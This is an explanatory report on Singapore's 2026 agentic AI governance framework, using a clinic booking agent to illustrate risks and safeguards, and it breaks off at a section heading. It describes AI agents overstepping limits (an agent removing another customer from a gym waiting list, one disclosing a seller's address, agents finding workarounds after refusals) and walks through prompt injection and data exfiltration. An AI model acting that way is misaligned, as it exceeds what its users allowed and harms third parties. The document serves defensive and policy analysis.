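# Risks of autonomous AI agents in Singapore's January 2026 agentic AI governance framework

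## What did Singapore publish, and which risks does it name?

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI agents. An agent here is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal a user has set. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent might look something up in a database, write to a customer and then charge the customer's card. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops and regulates the country's information, communications and media sectors, wrote the framework. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

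The framework builds on a more general one from 2020, which dealt with traditional AI systems that classify, score or predict but leave the acting to people or fixed software. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the new framework is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds them in-house or uses someone else's.

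Teo told reporters that organisations were still working out how to build their agent systems, and the government wanted to state its expectations before they finished. She said the framework was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", but that some expectations were better than none. Her remarks appeared in a Straits Times report that also ran in The Star as *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents*. She chose Davos for the launch partly to reach foreign providers with clients in Singapore.

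The framework is non-binding, as lawyers at Covington note in Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* also describes compliance as voluntary, but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May 2026, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) began its written answer by describing the framework as guidance.

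Singapore published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, with a further update on 5 June. Most of each document sets out four groups of measures, covering limits on agents, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of users. The discussion of risk takes up only about two pages in version 1.0 and three in version 1.5, and it depends on a description of an agent's components.

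### The parts of an agent

A private clinic might use an AI agent to handle its bookings. When a patient writes in for an appointment, the agent reads the patient's records and the doctors' calendar, picks a slot, emails a confirmation and takes a deposit by card.

Version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that experts have no agreed definition of an agent, then divides one into six parts. Three of these, the model, instructions and memory, are also found in simpler applications built on language models. The model interprets inputs and works out what to do with them. Instructions are text in ordinary language that sets the agent's role and limits, such as a rule that it may offer appointments only in the next eight weeks. Memory is stored information the model can use, such as a patient's earlier messages.

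Planning, tools and protocols make the application an agent. Planning means the model can produce a series of steps for a task, such as finding the patient, checking which kind of appointment is due, looking for a free slot, sending the email and charging the deposit. A tool is a function the model can call to read or affect another system. The clinic's agent has tools for records, calendar, email and payments. Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources through servers, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to other agents. The clinic might reach its payment company through an MCP server that somebody else runs.

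In version 1.5, IMDA added two more parts that an agent "usually" has: controls, such as access restrictions and human approvals, and a system for logging and monitoring. The clinic's agent could book appointments without either.

Deployers often use several agents together, and IMDA describes three common arrangements. Agents may work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. A supervising agent may coordinate specialist agents. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. A larger clinic might have one agent to read incoming messages, another to manage the calendar and a third to handle money.

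### Action-space and autonomy

Two clinics could buy the same model and face very different risks if they let the agent do different things. IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide when and how to act towards its goal.

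Action-space depends partly on which systems the agent can reach. Some agents run only in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which they can affect nothing else. Others can reach the organisation's internal systems or other companies' external services. Action-space also depends on whether the agent can write to a system or only read it. With read-only access to the calendar, the clinic's agent could suggest a slot but not delete one. IMDA singles out the computer use agent, whose main tool is a computer and a browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same screen, so the deployer no longer has a short list of tools to check.

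An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent given a detailed procedure has few decisions to make at each stage, while one told to use its own judgement can design the whole workflow. For human involvement, IMDA uses a four-level scale, citing work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

Under "agent proposes, human operates", the clinic's receptionist approves every step, including opening a record. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent handles routine steps alone but waits for approval at significant ones; IMDA's examples are writing to a database and making a payment. The receptionist can also pause the agent or take over at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. If the clinic sets that amount at S$200,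 a S$50 deposit goes through without review, but a S$500 deposit waits for approval. Under "agent operates, human observes", the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary separately. In version 1.5, IMDA illustrates this with two designs for a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything or reach outside systems, so it has a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA also observes that most agents in companies are hybrids, with fixed rules for some of the work and freedom in the rest. The clinic's agent would probably be a hybrid.

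### Where the risks come from

IMDA divides its account of risk into sources and outcomes. It begins the part on sources by saying that the risks themselves are familiar. Agents are software, so they inherit software weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the system executes them. They also run on language models and inherit the faults of those models. Language models hallucinate, which means they present false statements as true, and they can be biased or leak data. They are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

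The new part is where these faults appear. An agent that hallucinates while planning produces a wrong plan, whereas a chatbot would have produced a wrong sentence. The clinic's agent might plan its steps around a follow-up appointment that no doctor ordered, and then carry out each step of that mistaken plan correctly.

The agent may call a tool that does not exist, call a real one with the wrong input, or call tools in a biased way. Tools also make prompt injection more dangerous because they connect the agent to other systems. An attacker who gets instructions in front of the agent may be able to extract or alter any data the agent can reach. A patient's email to the clinic could contain such instructions.

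Protocols add a separate risk because they are new and deployers may set them up badly. IMDA gives the example of an untrusted MCP server containing code that sends the user's data elsewhere. Such a server could leak data even if the agent's own model and instructions were sound.

The last source of risk is interaction between the components of one agent or between several agents. IMDA gives two examples in version 1.0. In a supply chain, one agent hallucinates an inventory figure and passes it on, and the agents downstream order far too much or too little stock. In a factory, agents that manage machines and inventory coordinate to meet production goals but over-prioritise one machine, causing an unplanned bottleneck.

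These are all illustrations of what could happen, and IMDA does not estimate how often any of them occurs. The categories come largely from other bodies. The footnotes credit the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for the inherited weaknesses and the World Economic Forum for the failures of interacting agents. The risk pages are therefore best read as a guide to where agents could fail.

### Five harmful outcomes

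IMDA also lists five real-world outcomes that can follow when an agent malfunctions or an attacker exploits it.

- Erroneous actions are simply incorrect ones. IMDA's example could have come from the clinic: an agent fixes an appointment on the wrong date, and the patient's health may suffer for it.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, whatever the cause. The clinic's agent would commit one if it charged a S$500 deposit that the clinic's rules reserve for a manager's approval.
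- Biased or unfair actions lead to unfair results, especially between groups of people. IMDA mentions hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers; the clinic's agent might give the earliest slots to patients who write fluent English.
- Data breaches expose or manipulate sensitive data. An attacker might trick the agent into revealing a patient's record, or the agent might email a test result to the wrong person because it failed to treat the result as sensitive.
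- Disruption to connected systems is damage to whatever the agent touches. IMDA's examples are the deletion of a company's live code and a flood of requests that overwhelms an outside service, as might happen if the clinic's agent retried a failed payment thousands of times.

The list groups harms by what happened, with little about their causes, so the categories overlap. For example, sending a test result to the wrong patient is both an erroneous action and a data breach. "Data breach" is also broader here than in everyday use, because it includes an agent wrongly altering a medical record even if no outsider sees it. Harms in the same category can also need different defences. Better security would help against an attacker who tricks the clinic's agent, but it would not help when the agent misjudges what is sensitive.

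Some recent incidents fit the list closely. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, described an agent in Australia whose user had asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and removed another customer from the waiting list. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. The gym case looks like an unauthorised action, assuming the user had not asked the agent to remove anyone, and the Canadian case looks like a data breach without an attacker. These two cases show that such events have happened, but not how common they are.

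### Where "unauthorised payments and personal data theft" comes from

Many readers will have learned about the framework from news reports, which describe its risks more briefly. The Straits Times report, as republished by The Star, opens with a warning about AI systems that can pull information from multiple databases and act on their own. It names the new dangers as "potential unauthorised payments and personal data theft". Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (23 January 2026) lists two similar risks, unauthorised payments and the exposure of sensitive data that agents can access.

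Neither phrase is on IMDA's list of five outcomes. The framework's executive summary gives making a payment and updating a customer database as examples of changes an agent can make to its environment, and payment appears again in the scale of human involvement as a step that may need approval. The press wording most likely comes from the launch statement. In one sentence, MDDI mentioned access to sensitive data, gave "making a payment" as an example of what agents can do, and named "unauthorised or erroneous actions" as a new risk. A journalist could easily have joined the payment to the word "unauthorised".

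The newspaper's summary is fair enough. An unapproved payment is a clear example of an unauthorised action, and probably the one readers would worry about first. "Personal data theft" is less precise. It covers an attacker who uses an agent to get at private records, but leaves out an agent that discloses data by mistake or corrupts it, and confidential material that is not personal, such as trade secrets. The remark about multiple databases is also the newspaper's own interpretation. IMDA writes more generally of access to sensitive data, and of tools that search and update an organisation's databases.

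The phrase also covers only two of the five outcomes. Further down, the newspaper gave an example of a third, the medical appointment on the wrong date, but it left out unfair decisions and disruption to other systems.

### What version 1.5 added

IMDA published the revision during ATxSummit 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). It is much longer than the January text, largely because of fifteen case studies, including IMDA's own on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that works as a personal assistant. The names of the five outcomes did not change. The table shows how the account of risk changed between versions 1.0 and 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

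| Part of the account | Version 1.0 | Added in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Hallucination leads to a wrong plan | Misreading of the user's intent; plans that contradict that intent or drift from an earlier plan |
| Tools | Non-existent tools, wrong inputs, biased calls, injection | Calls to the wrong tool |
| Unauthorised actions | Breach of company policy or standard procedure | Breach of an explicit human instruction |
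| Data breaches | Exposure or manipulation, by attack or by mistake | A note that agents generally have greater access to data than plain language models, and can wrongly modify it as well as leak it |
| Speed and volume | Not listed | Actions too fast for oversight to stop in time; tired or over-trusting approvers |
| Spread of errors | From one agent to other agents | From one step to later steps |
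| Several agents together | Unplanned competition or coordination | Leaks through shared memory; agent sprawl; miscoordination, conflict and collusion |
| Factors that raise risk | Seven or so, including data access, reversibility and autonomy | Agents from an outside supplier; complexity of the whole system |

Two small wording changes in version 1.5 broaden the risks it describes. In version 1.0, the example of an escalating mistake involved several agents, each passing its output to the next. IMDA now describes a mistake in one step that grows across later steps, which also covers the clinic's single agent. If that agent starts with the wrong patient number, the record, the slot, the email and the deposit will all be wrong. The new wording on unauthorised actions also covers breaches of explicit human instructions. If the receptionist tells the agent to check with her before it charges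 anyone, and it charges someone anyway, that is an unauthorised action even if the clinic never wrote a policy on deposits.

The largest addition is a separate section on systemic and multi-agent risks. Agent sprawl is the spread of agents through an organisation without central management, until nobody knows where they all came from or whether the old ones work with the new. Conflict arises when agents pursue different goals. For example, a customer support agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Agents can also collude without being instructed to. Pricing agents at rival companies could watch one another's prices and settle at a higher level. Researchers have studied this behaviour in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. IMDA writes that the extent to which multi-agent systems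 bring qualitatively different risks "is still being studied".

No later version appears to have followed by early December 2026, but the government continued related work. In January MDDI had said that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents, and these were released on 14 October as a starter kit. According to Chee, the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it keeps to its permissions. A week earlier, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How had told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, the journalist Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. On 4 November another Senior Minister of State, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners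 on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

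## Why do access to many databases and independent action create risks that earlier AI systems did not?

Earlier AI systems mostly produced output for a person to look at, such as a score or a paragraph, while an agent's output goes to other software, which carries it out. In its launch statement, MDDI distinguished agents from both traditional and generative AI by their ability to take actions for a user. With that ability, an agent can also take many steps before anyone checks its work, it combines data from separate systems, and text from outsiders can steer it.

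### The same clinic with three systems

Suppose the clinic starts with a model that uses a patient's attendance history and the time of the slot to estimate the probability of a missed appointment. Every morning the receptionist gets a list of the patients most likely to miss their appointments and phones them. When an estimate is wrong, she makes a needless call, or a patient who needed a reminder doesn't get one.

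Traditional AI can also trigger actions without human review. The clinic could link the scores directly to software that double-books any slot with a probability above 0.7, without the receptionist checking them. A wrong score would then leave one doctor with two patients at the same time. But it could not cause the software to open a medical record or charge a card, because the software can only double-book.

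Next the clinic adds a chatbot that drafts replies to patients. It can go wrong in many more ways because it can write anything. For example, it might tell a patient to eat before a blood test that requires fasting. A receptionist who reads the draft carefully will catch the mistake. If the clinic lets the chatbot answer patients directly, the patient may not recognise the mistake and may come to harm. Even then, the chatbot does not change the clinic's records, calendar or accounts.

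Suppose the booking agent does this work instead, and two patients share a name. The first writes in about a rash. The agent opens the second patient's record, books the slot, emails that patient a confirmation that mentions the rash, and charges a deposit to the wrong card. The receptionist probably finds out when one of the patients phones to complain. She can free the slot and refund the deposit, but she can't undo the disclosure to the second patient.

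Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call a chatbot's harmful statement a failure of content and an agent's harmful act a failure of authorisation. A filter that checks wording may catch a dangerous sentence, but it can't tell whether an order to charge S$50 to the card on file is harmful. The order is harmful only if nobody authorised it, and its wording is the same either way. US officials made a similar distinction when they asked for advice on agent security in January 2026. According to Hansen, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, they wanted comments only on agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and left out chatbots that don't act autonomously.

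OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent, each processing invoices, respond to a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. The program stops because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal would help it process invoices, and try to pay. The supplier and the amount might both be within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. An agent can improvise much as an employee does, and at the speed of software, but it may continue where an employee or a conventional program would have stopped.

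### Many steps before anyone looks

OpenAI suggests measuring an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. The clinic's prediction model can at most put a name on a list, and the chatbot can at most write a bad draft, because a receptionist checks its drafts.

The booking agent's maximum effect depends on where the clinic has put its checkpoints, where a person must approve before the agent continues. The S$200 approval limit from the earlier example covers only payments. The agent can still open every record, rearrange the calendar and send any number of emails without reaching a checkpoint. The worst case is probably the disclosure of the whole patient list, though a manager who looked at the payment limit might put the maximum effect at S$200.

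A checkpoint can also come too late to protect data. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' case files and drafts a reply for a person to approve. The approver can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the files, and the data may still get out by another route. OpenAI therefore advises deployers to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends. In a long run of unreviewed steps, each step may also build on an earlier mistake.

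### Records that meet in one context

A language model works from its context, which is all the text available to it at one time: its instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools have returned. When the clinic's agent looks something up, the software around the model copies the answer into the context. The clinic may strictly limit who can open the records system, but those limits protect the data only inside that system. Once the context contains a diagnosis, a phone number and a stranger's email, the model can use any of them in whatever it writes next.

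Combining records can also reveal facts that no single record contains. Suppose the calendar lists patients by number and shows only that patient 4417 comes every second Tuesday. The staff rota shows that the doctor on those Tuesdays runs the HIV clinic. The billing file matches number 4417 to a name and home address. Anyone with all three can work out that a named person is probably receiving HIV treatment. Five sources allow 26 combinations of two or more, and the clinic is unlikely to have checked them all.

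Organisations linked databases long before agents existed, but an analyst who wanted to join a clinic's billing file to its calendar had to write a query, which the clinic could allow or refuse. An agent may make the same link while answering a patient's question that involves both files. This is the strongest argument for the Straits Times's remark about multiple databases.

Some companies deliberately combine their data in this way because it makes agents more useful. In version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA describes Stability Solutions, a software company based in the US and Singapore that gives its 26 in-house agents access to as much information as possible. If its engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can tell them about marketing activities that the upgrade might disrupt. The company also built an agent for outsiders to talk to, and employees check outsiders' messages before that agent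 receives them. The outside agent uses a separate, selected set of data instead of the common pool. However, the in-house agents select this data, so the separation depends partly on a model's judgement of what is sensitive.

Dividing the work among several narrow agents also helps keep data separate, and IMDA recommends this for the OpenClaw platform. The benefit is smaller if the agents share a memory, which IMDA notes they often have to do.

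### How prompt injection works

The clinic's agent also reads text from people the clinic doesn't know, which exposes it to prompt injection.

1. The agent starts an ordinary task, such as answering the morning's emails.
2. The software around the model assembles its input: the clinic's instructions, the task, a list of tools and the text of the emails. All of this becomes one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
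3. One email comes from an attacker. Along with a normal-looking request, it contains sentences worded as orders to the agent, perhaps formatted so that a human reader wouldn't notice them.
4. The model continues the sequence. If the attacker's sentences influence it enough, the continuation is a tool call that serves the attacker, such as a search for a record that the task didn't need.
5. The software runs the call. The records system checks the agent's credentials, finds them valid and returns the data, which enters the context.
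6. The model continues from there, and its next call may send the data out or change something. The agent may then finish the morning's bookings as usual, so that the receptionist has no reason to look.

The attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into the records system, because the agent can open patients' files. Security specialists call this kind of weakness a confused deputy, in which a program with extensive rights uses them on behalf of someone who has few.

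Prompt injection can also work on language models that are not agents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's language model will approve it. The result is a bad recommendation, which a person can still reject. Once a model can call tools, David C argues, designers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do.

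Developers sometimes dismiss prompt injection because they mistake it for jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something it shouldn't. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complains about this confusion in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A company may reasonably not care if a user coaxes an embarrassing answer out of its chatbot, but in prompt injection the user is usually the victim.

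### Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

For decades, computer systems have failed to keep data separate from commands. Narisetty and colleagues trace the pattern from the 1990s, when attackers supplied data that overflowed the memory set aside for it and changed how the program ran. SQL injection attacked databases in a similar way, and cross-site scripting attacked web pages.

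Engineers solved these problems mainly by restructuring the software. A parameterised database query, for example, sets the command before adding the user's input. The database then can't treat the input as a command, so nobody has to recognise a malicious entry.

A language model processes instructions and data the same way, David C explains, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. English lacks the grammar that lets software tell a command from a value in a database language, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models don't keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably creates one.

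Developers label the parts of a model's input as coming from the user or from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models still infer the source of text largely from its writing style.

Labels, training and filters can still make an attack less likely to work. Willison objects that attackers choose their wording and can keep trying. He points out that a product that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. David C gives similar advice about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly.

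Willison and David C disagree about how to describe the problem. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 after SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection will expect a cure. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but that deployers can only limit what a language model is able to do. Willison also writes that nobody knows a completely reliable way to prevent these attacks, so the dispute is mostly about what the name leads people to expect.

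### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Even if a model may follow planted instructions, a deployer can still try to limit the harm. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, because the attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to reach the model, and a way to get the data out.

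The booking agent uses all three to do its job. It reads records to find out which appointment is due, reads emails because patients send them, and sends emails to confirm bookings. Removing the email tool may not be enough to stop data from leaving. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the data.

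His example of the full combination is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Through that one MCP server, an agent could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes. More often, the combination arises when a user connects tools from several suppliers. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, and says that the suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes support his argument, since removing one ingredient was enough to stop the theft. But a supplier can do this only for its own product. If the clinic connects one company's email tool to another company's records tool, neither supplier is responsible for the combination.

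Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which IMDA lists among the further resources in version 1.5, turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work alone; at the least, a person should approve its actions or there should be another reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. It therefore covers a planted instruction that makes the agent delete a calendar, which falls outside Willison's trifecta because nothing is stolen.

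The clinic could follow the rule in several ways, each with a cost.

| What the clinic removes | How it could do so | What it gives up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent works only from requests that staff have checked and entered | Automatic handling of patients' emails | Staff copy in planted text, or the agent misreads a genuine request |
| Sensitive data and systems | The agent sees free slots but no records or card details | Checking which appointment a patient needs; taking deposits | A planted instruction fills the calendar with false bookings |
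| Unsupervised action | Staff approve every email, booking and charge | Most of the time saved | Staff approve without reading |

The false bookings show that Meta's rule is ambiguous about which systems count as sensitive. An agent that reads strangers' emails and writes to the calendar, but never sees a patient's record, has only two properties if the calendar doesn't count as sensitive. Yet an attacker could use the agent to block every appointment for a month. The clinic has to decide what counts, and it may think first of privacy even though disruption would hurt it just as much.

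Splitting the task may be less of a sacrifice than giving up part of it. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software site martinfowler.com, recommends dividing work so that each part lacks at least one of Willison's three ingredients. At the clinic, one agent could read emails and fill in a form with a patient number, a preferred date and a type of appointment. A second agent, with access to the records, would see the form but not the emails. IMDA makes a related suggestion in version 1.5, that agents communicate in fixed formats so that fewer stray instructions pass between them. The clinic would have to leave a comments box off the form, because free text would let an attacker's sentences through again.

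In a case study in version 1.5, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll with an agent that can start payments without seeing private data. Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside a sealed hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons an item needs attention. The case study describes the risk of a leak from the agent's context as "eliminated by design", which is plausible because the agent can't reveal data it never receives. The agent could still start a wrong payment, so the company also sets a ceiling on the total transfer before each run, and the hardware blocks anything outside the approved limits.

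The trifecta and the Rule of Two both address attacks. Meta states that its rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive permissions. The case of the two patients with the same name involved no attacker, and an agent that worked only from checked requests could make the same mistake while satisfying the rule.

### Counting the paths

The number of possible leak paths grows quickly as an agent gains data sources and tools. Suppose the clinic's agent can read five sources: incoming emails, patient records, the doctors' calendar, the billing file and its own stored notes. It also has four tools that reach outside the clinic: email, text messages, card payments and a web browser. Data from any source could leave through any tool, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible leak paths. The payment tool counts because a payment reference can contain text.

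If the clinic removes text messages, payments and the browser, 5 × 1 = 5 paths remain. If it instead removes three sources and keeps all four tools, 2 × 4 = 8 remain. Adding a fifth outbound tool to the original setup creates five more paths on top of the 20, and adding a sixth source instead creates four more, although the person who connects either one may think of it as one small addition.

The count is only a rough guide, because it shows how many paths someone would have to check but not how likely a leak is on any of them. The five remaining paths all run through email, which may well have been the most dangerous tool already, and an attacker needs only one. The paths also carry different data, and a leaked calendar is less serious than a leaked set of diagnoses. If none of the five sources contained text from outsiders, an attacker would have no obvious way to begin, but the agent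 could still send data down any of the 20 paths by mistake.

### Are the risks new?

In version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA writes that "the risks themselves are familiar" and appear differently in agents. But five pages later it writes that "agents bring new risks", especially because they can access sensitive data and change their environment. MDDI's launch statement also mentions "potential new risks".

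The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told US officials in March that the most pressing threat was people sharing their own login credentials with agents, rather than a new technical exploit. This is a familiar problem, much like a clinic lending its receptionist's password to a temporary worker.

The OpenID Foundation was responding to a request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, CAISI acknowledged that some of the risks overlap with those of other software but held that agents "present unique security challenges". In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents present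 novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a think tank's review of the more than 80 substantive comments, found that the most common request was to extend existing rules rather than build new ones. Yet the commenters treated agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, usually because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, authority delegated by a user, lasting memory, and many steps at machine speed. The commenters chose to reply, and many work for companies that sell agents or security products. Such companies could gain from calling the threat new and from asking governments not to write new rules for it.

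The clinic's receptionist already has the same combination, because she can open records, read emails from strangers, send messages and take payments. Criminals have long used phishing emails to trick people in her position. Many office jobs therefore involve the trifecta, and in that sense IMDA is right that the danger is familiar.

Until recently, a persuasive email could trick the clinic's receptionist but not its conventional booking software, which could not act on ordinary prose. An agent can, and it differs from the receptionist in ways that help an attacker. She would probably become suspicious after the tenth strange message and could ask a colleague, while an agent may treat each message as a new task. Many clinics might also use the same model, so wording that works on one agent could work on others.

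The other strong argument that these risks are new is that prompt injection has no dependable fix. SQL injection also confuses data with commands, but engineers know how to prevent it reliably. IMDA's sentence is accurate about the individual faults but less helpful as a description of the whole agent, which can be deceived like an employee and acts at the speed of software.

### What each view implies for safeguards

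A clinic that regards the risks as familiar would start with its existing security checklist. It would update its software, stop people sharing passwords, check its suppliers and give the agent only the tools and data its task requires (least privilege). If the OpenID Foundation is right about credentials, these ordinary measures might prevent more harm than any designed specifically for agents.

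The clinic can miss the risk if it reviews one component at a time. The email tool passes because staff already use email. The records tool passes because it can only read, and the calendar passes too. The clinic then approves an agent with all three of Willison's ingredients, even though no reviewer made an obvious mistake. A team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection may also buy a filter and assume the problem is solved.

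Someone who thinks the combination is new would review the whole agent and ask what it can still do after reading a stranger's text. David C relays a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While handling a patient's email, the clinic's agent could then see only that patient's appointments. An instruction planted in the email would get the attacker only what the patient could get by asking. The clinic would still need to verify who sent the email, because anyone can type another patient's name.

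Believing that agents need entirely new defences is also risky, because a deployer may wait for new products and standards while staff keep sharing passwords. Much of what this view calls for is old. Narisetty and colleagues describe recent systems that check every action against a fixed policy outside the model, and they trace the design to 1970s security research. IMDA recommends the same approach in version 1.5, advising deployers to block a tool through access controls, so that the agent can't call it, rather than rely on written instructions not to use it.

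Singapore's government has not settled on one view either. It applies existing guidelines to agents, but Teo said in October 2026 it was also considering stronger protection for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

In practice, this mostly changes when a deployer has to repeat a review. If the clinic connects a text-message tool that it already uses safely elsewhere, a check of the tool alone will find nothing wrong, but the clinic has to review the whole agent again because the agent can now text out information from any source it can read.

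## How does an agent come to act outside its authority?

When the clinic connects a text-message tool, its agent becomes able to send texts, but the clinic may never write a rule about whether it is allowed to. The receptionist who tells the agent to "let Mr Goh know" may have had an email in mind. IMDA defines an unauthorised action as one outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, so whether a text is unauthorised depends mainly on what the clinic allows.

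IMDA's vocabulary slightly blurs the difference between what an agent is allowed to do and what it can do. In version 1.5, the definition of action-space gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for the same thing. The two match only when the deployer sets up the agent so that it can do exactly what it is allowed to do. But a clinic's calendar tool usually comes with whatever functions its maker built in, including some the clinic never thought about.

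### Able, allowed and wanted

| What happens at the clinic | Can the agent do it? | Does the clinic allow it? | Did the receptionist want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a patient's whole medical history to see which appointment is due, though clinic rules limit it to the appointments page | Yes | No | She wanted the result and didn't think about the method |
| Asked to find a patient "anything earlier", the agent cancels somebody else's appointment to free the slot | Yes | No rule either way | No |
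| The agent looks up a neighbour's test result because the receptionist asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| The receptionist asks the agent to merge two duplicate records, but it has read-only access | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a receptionist asks an agent for her neighbour's test result, and the agent gives it to her. The agent did what its user asked, but the action was unauthorised because she had no right to the result.

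The cancelled appointment is harder to classify. One could argue that the clinic gave the agent control of the calendar, including cancellations, and that it merely made a bad decision, or that nobody gave it authority over other patients' bookings. Version 1.5 counts a breach of an explicit human instruction as unauthorised, but that resolves the case only if someone told the agent not to cancel other patients' appointments, and people rarely list everything they don't want an agent to do.

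The duplicate records are harmless as long as the agent stops and reports that it can't merge them. Several of the 2026 incidents began in much the same way, with an agent that could not finish its task using the means available to it.

### How the agent gets there

Sometimes the agent misinterprets the user's intent, which IMDA calls semantic misalignment. The receptionist types "clear Dr Lim's Friday", meaning that the agent should take no new bookings, but the agent cancels the eleven appointments already there. Each cancellation is a valid use of the calendar tool, so access controls don't stop it.

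Suppose the clinic then adds an instruction that the agent must ask a person before cancelling anything. The model still has to apply the rule correctly. It might treat moving an appointment to next month as rescheduling and not ask, or it might cancel without asking when it is forty steps into a long task. In its guidance on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that rules in a model's instructions may be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends that the surrounding system enforce approvals where possible. If the calendar software refuses any cancellation that lacks a staff member's approval, the agent cannot cancel without that approval, however the model interprets the rule.

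Excessive permissions increase the damage an agent's mistake can do, even though they don't cause the mistake. A clinic in a hurry might give its booking agent the practice manager's login, which can also delete patient records and edit staff accounts, although booking requires neither. An outsider who plants instructions in an email could also do more harm with that login by using the agent as a confused deputy.

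An agent can also overstep without an attacker or a misunderstanding, when it meets an obstacle and finds another way to finish its task. Employers often praise this in people. The clinic would want its agent to try a slow calendar again after a minute, but not to search its stored notes for a doctor's password after being refused access to a record. An error message doesn't always make clear whether an obstacle is accidental, like the slow calendar, or deliberate, like the refusal. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan quotes an expert who said nobody should be surprised when an agent given only a goal achieves it by means its user never intended.

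### Whose rights does the agent use?

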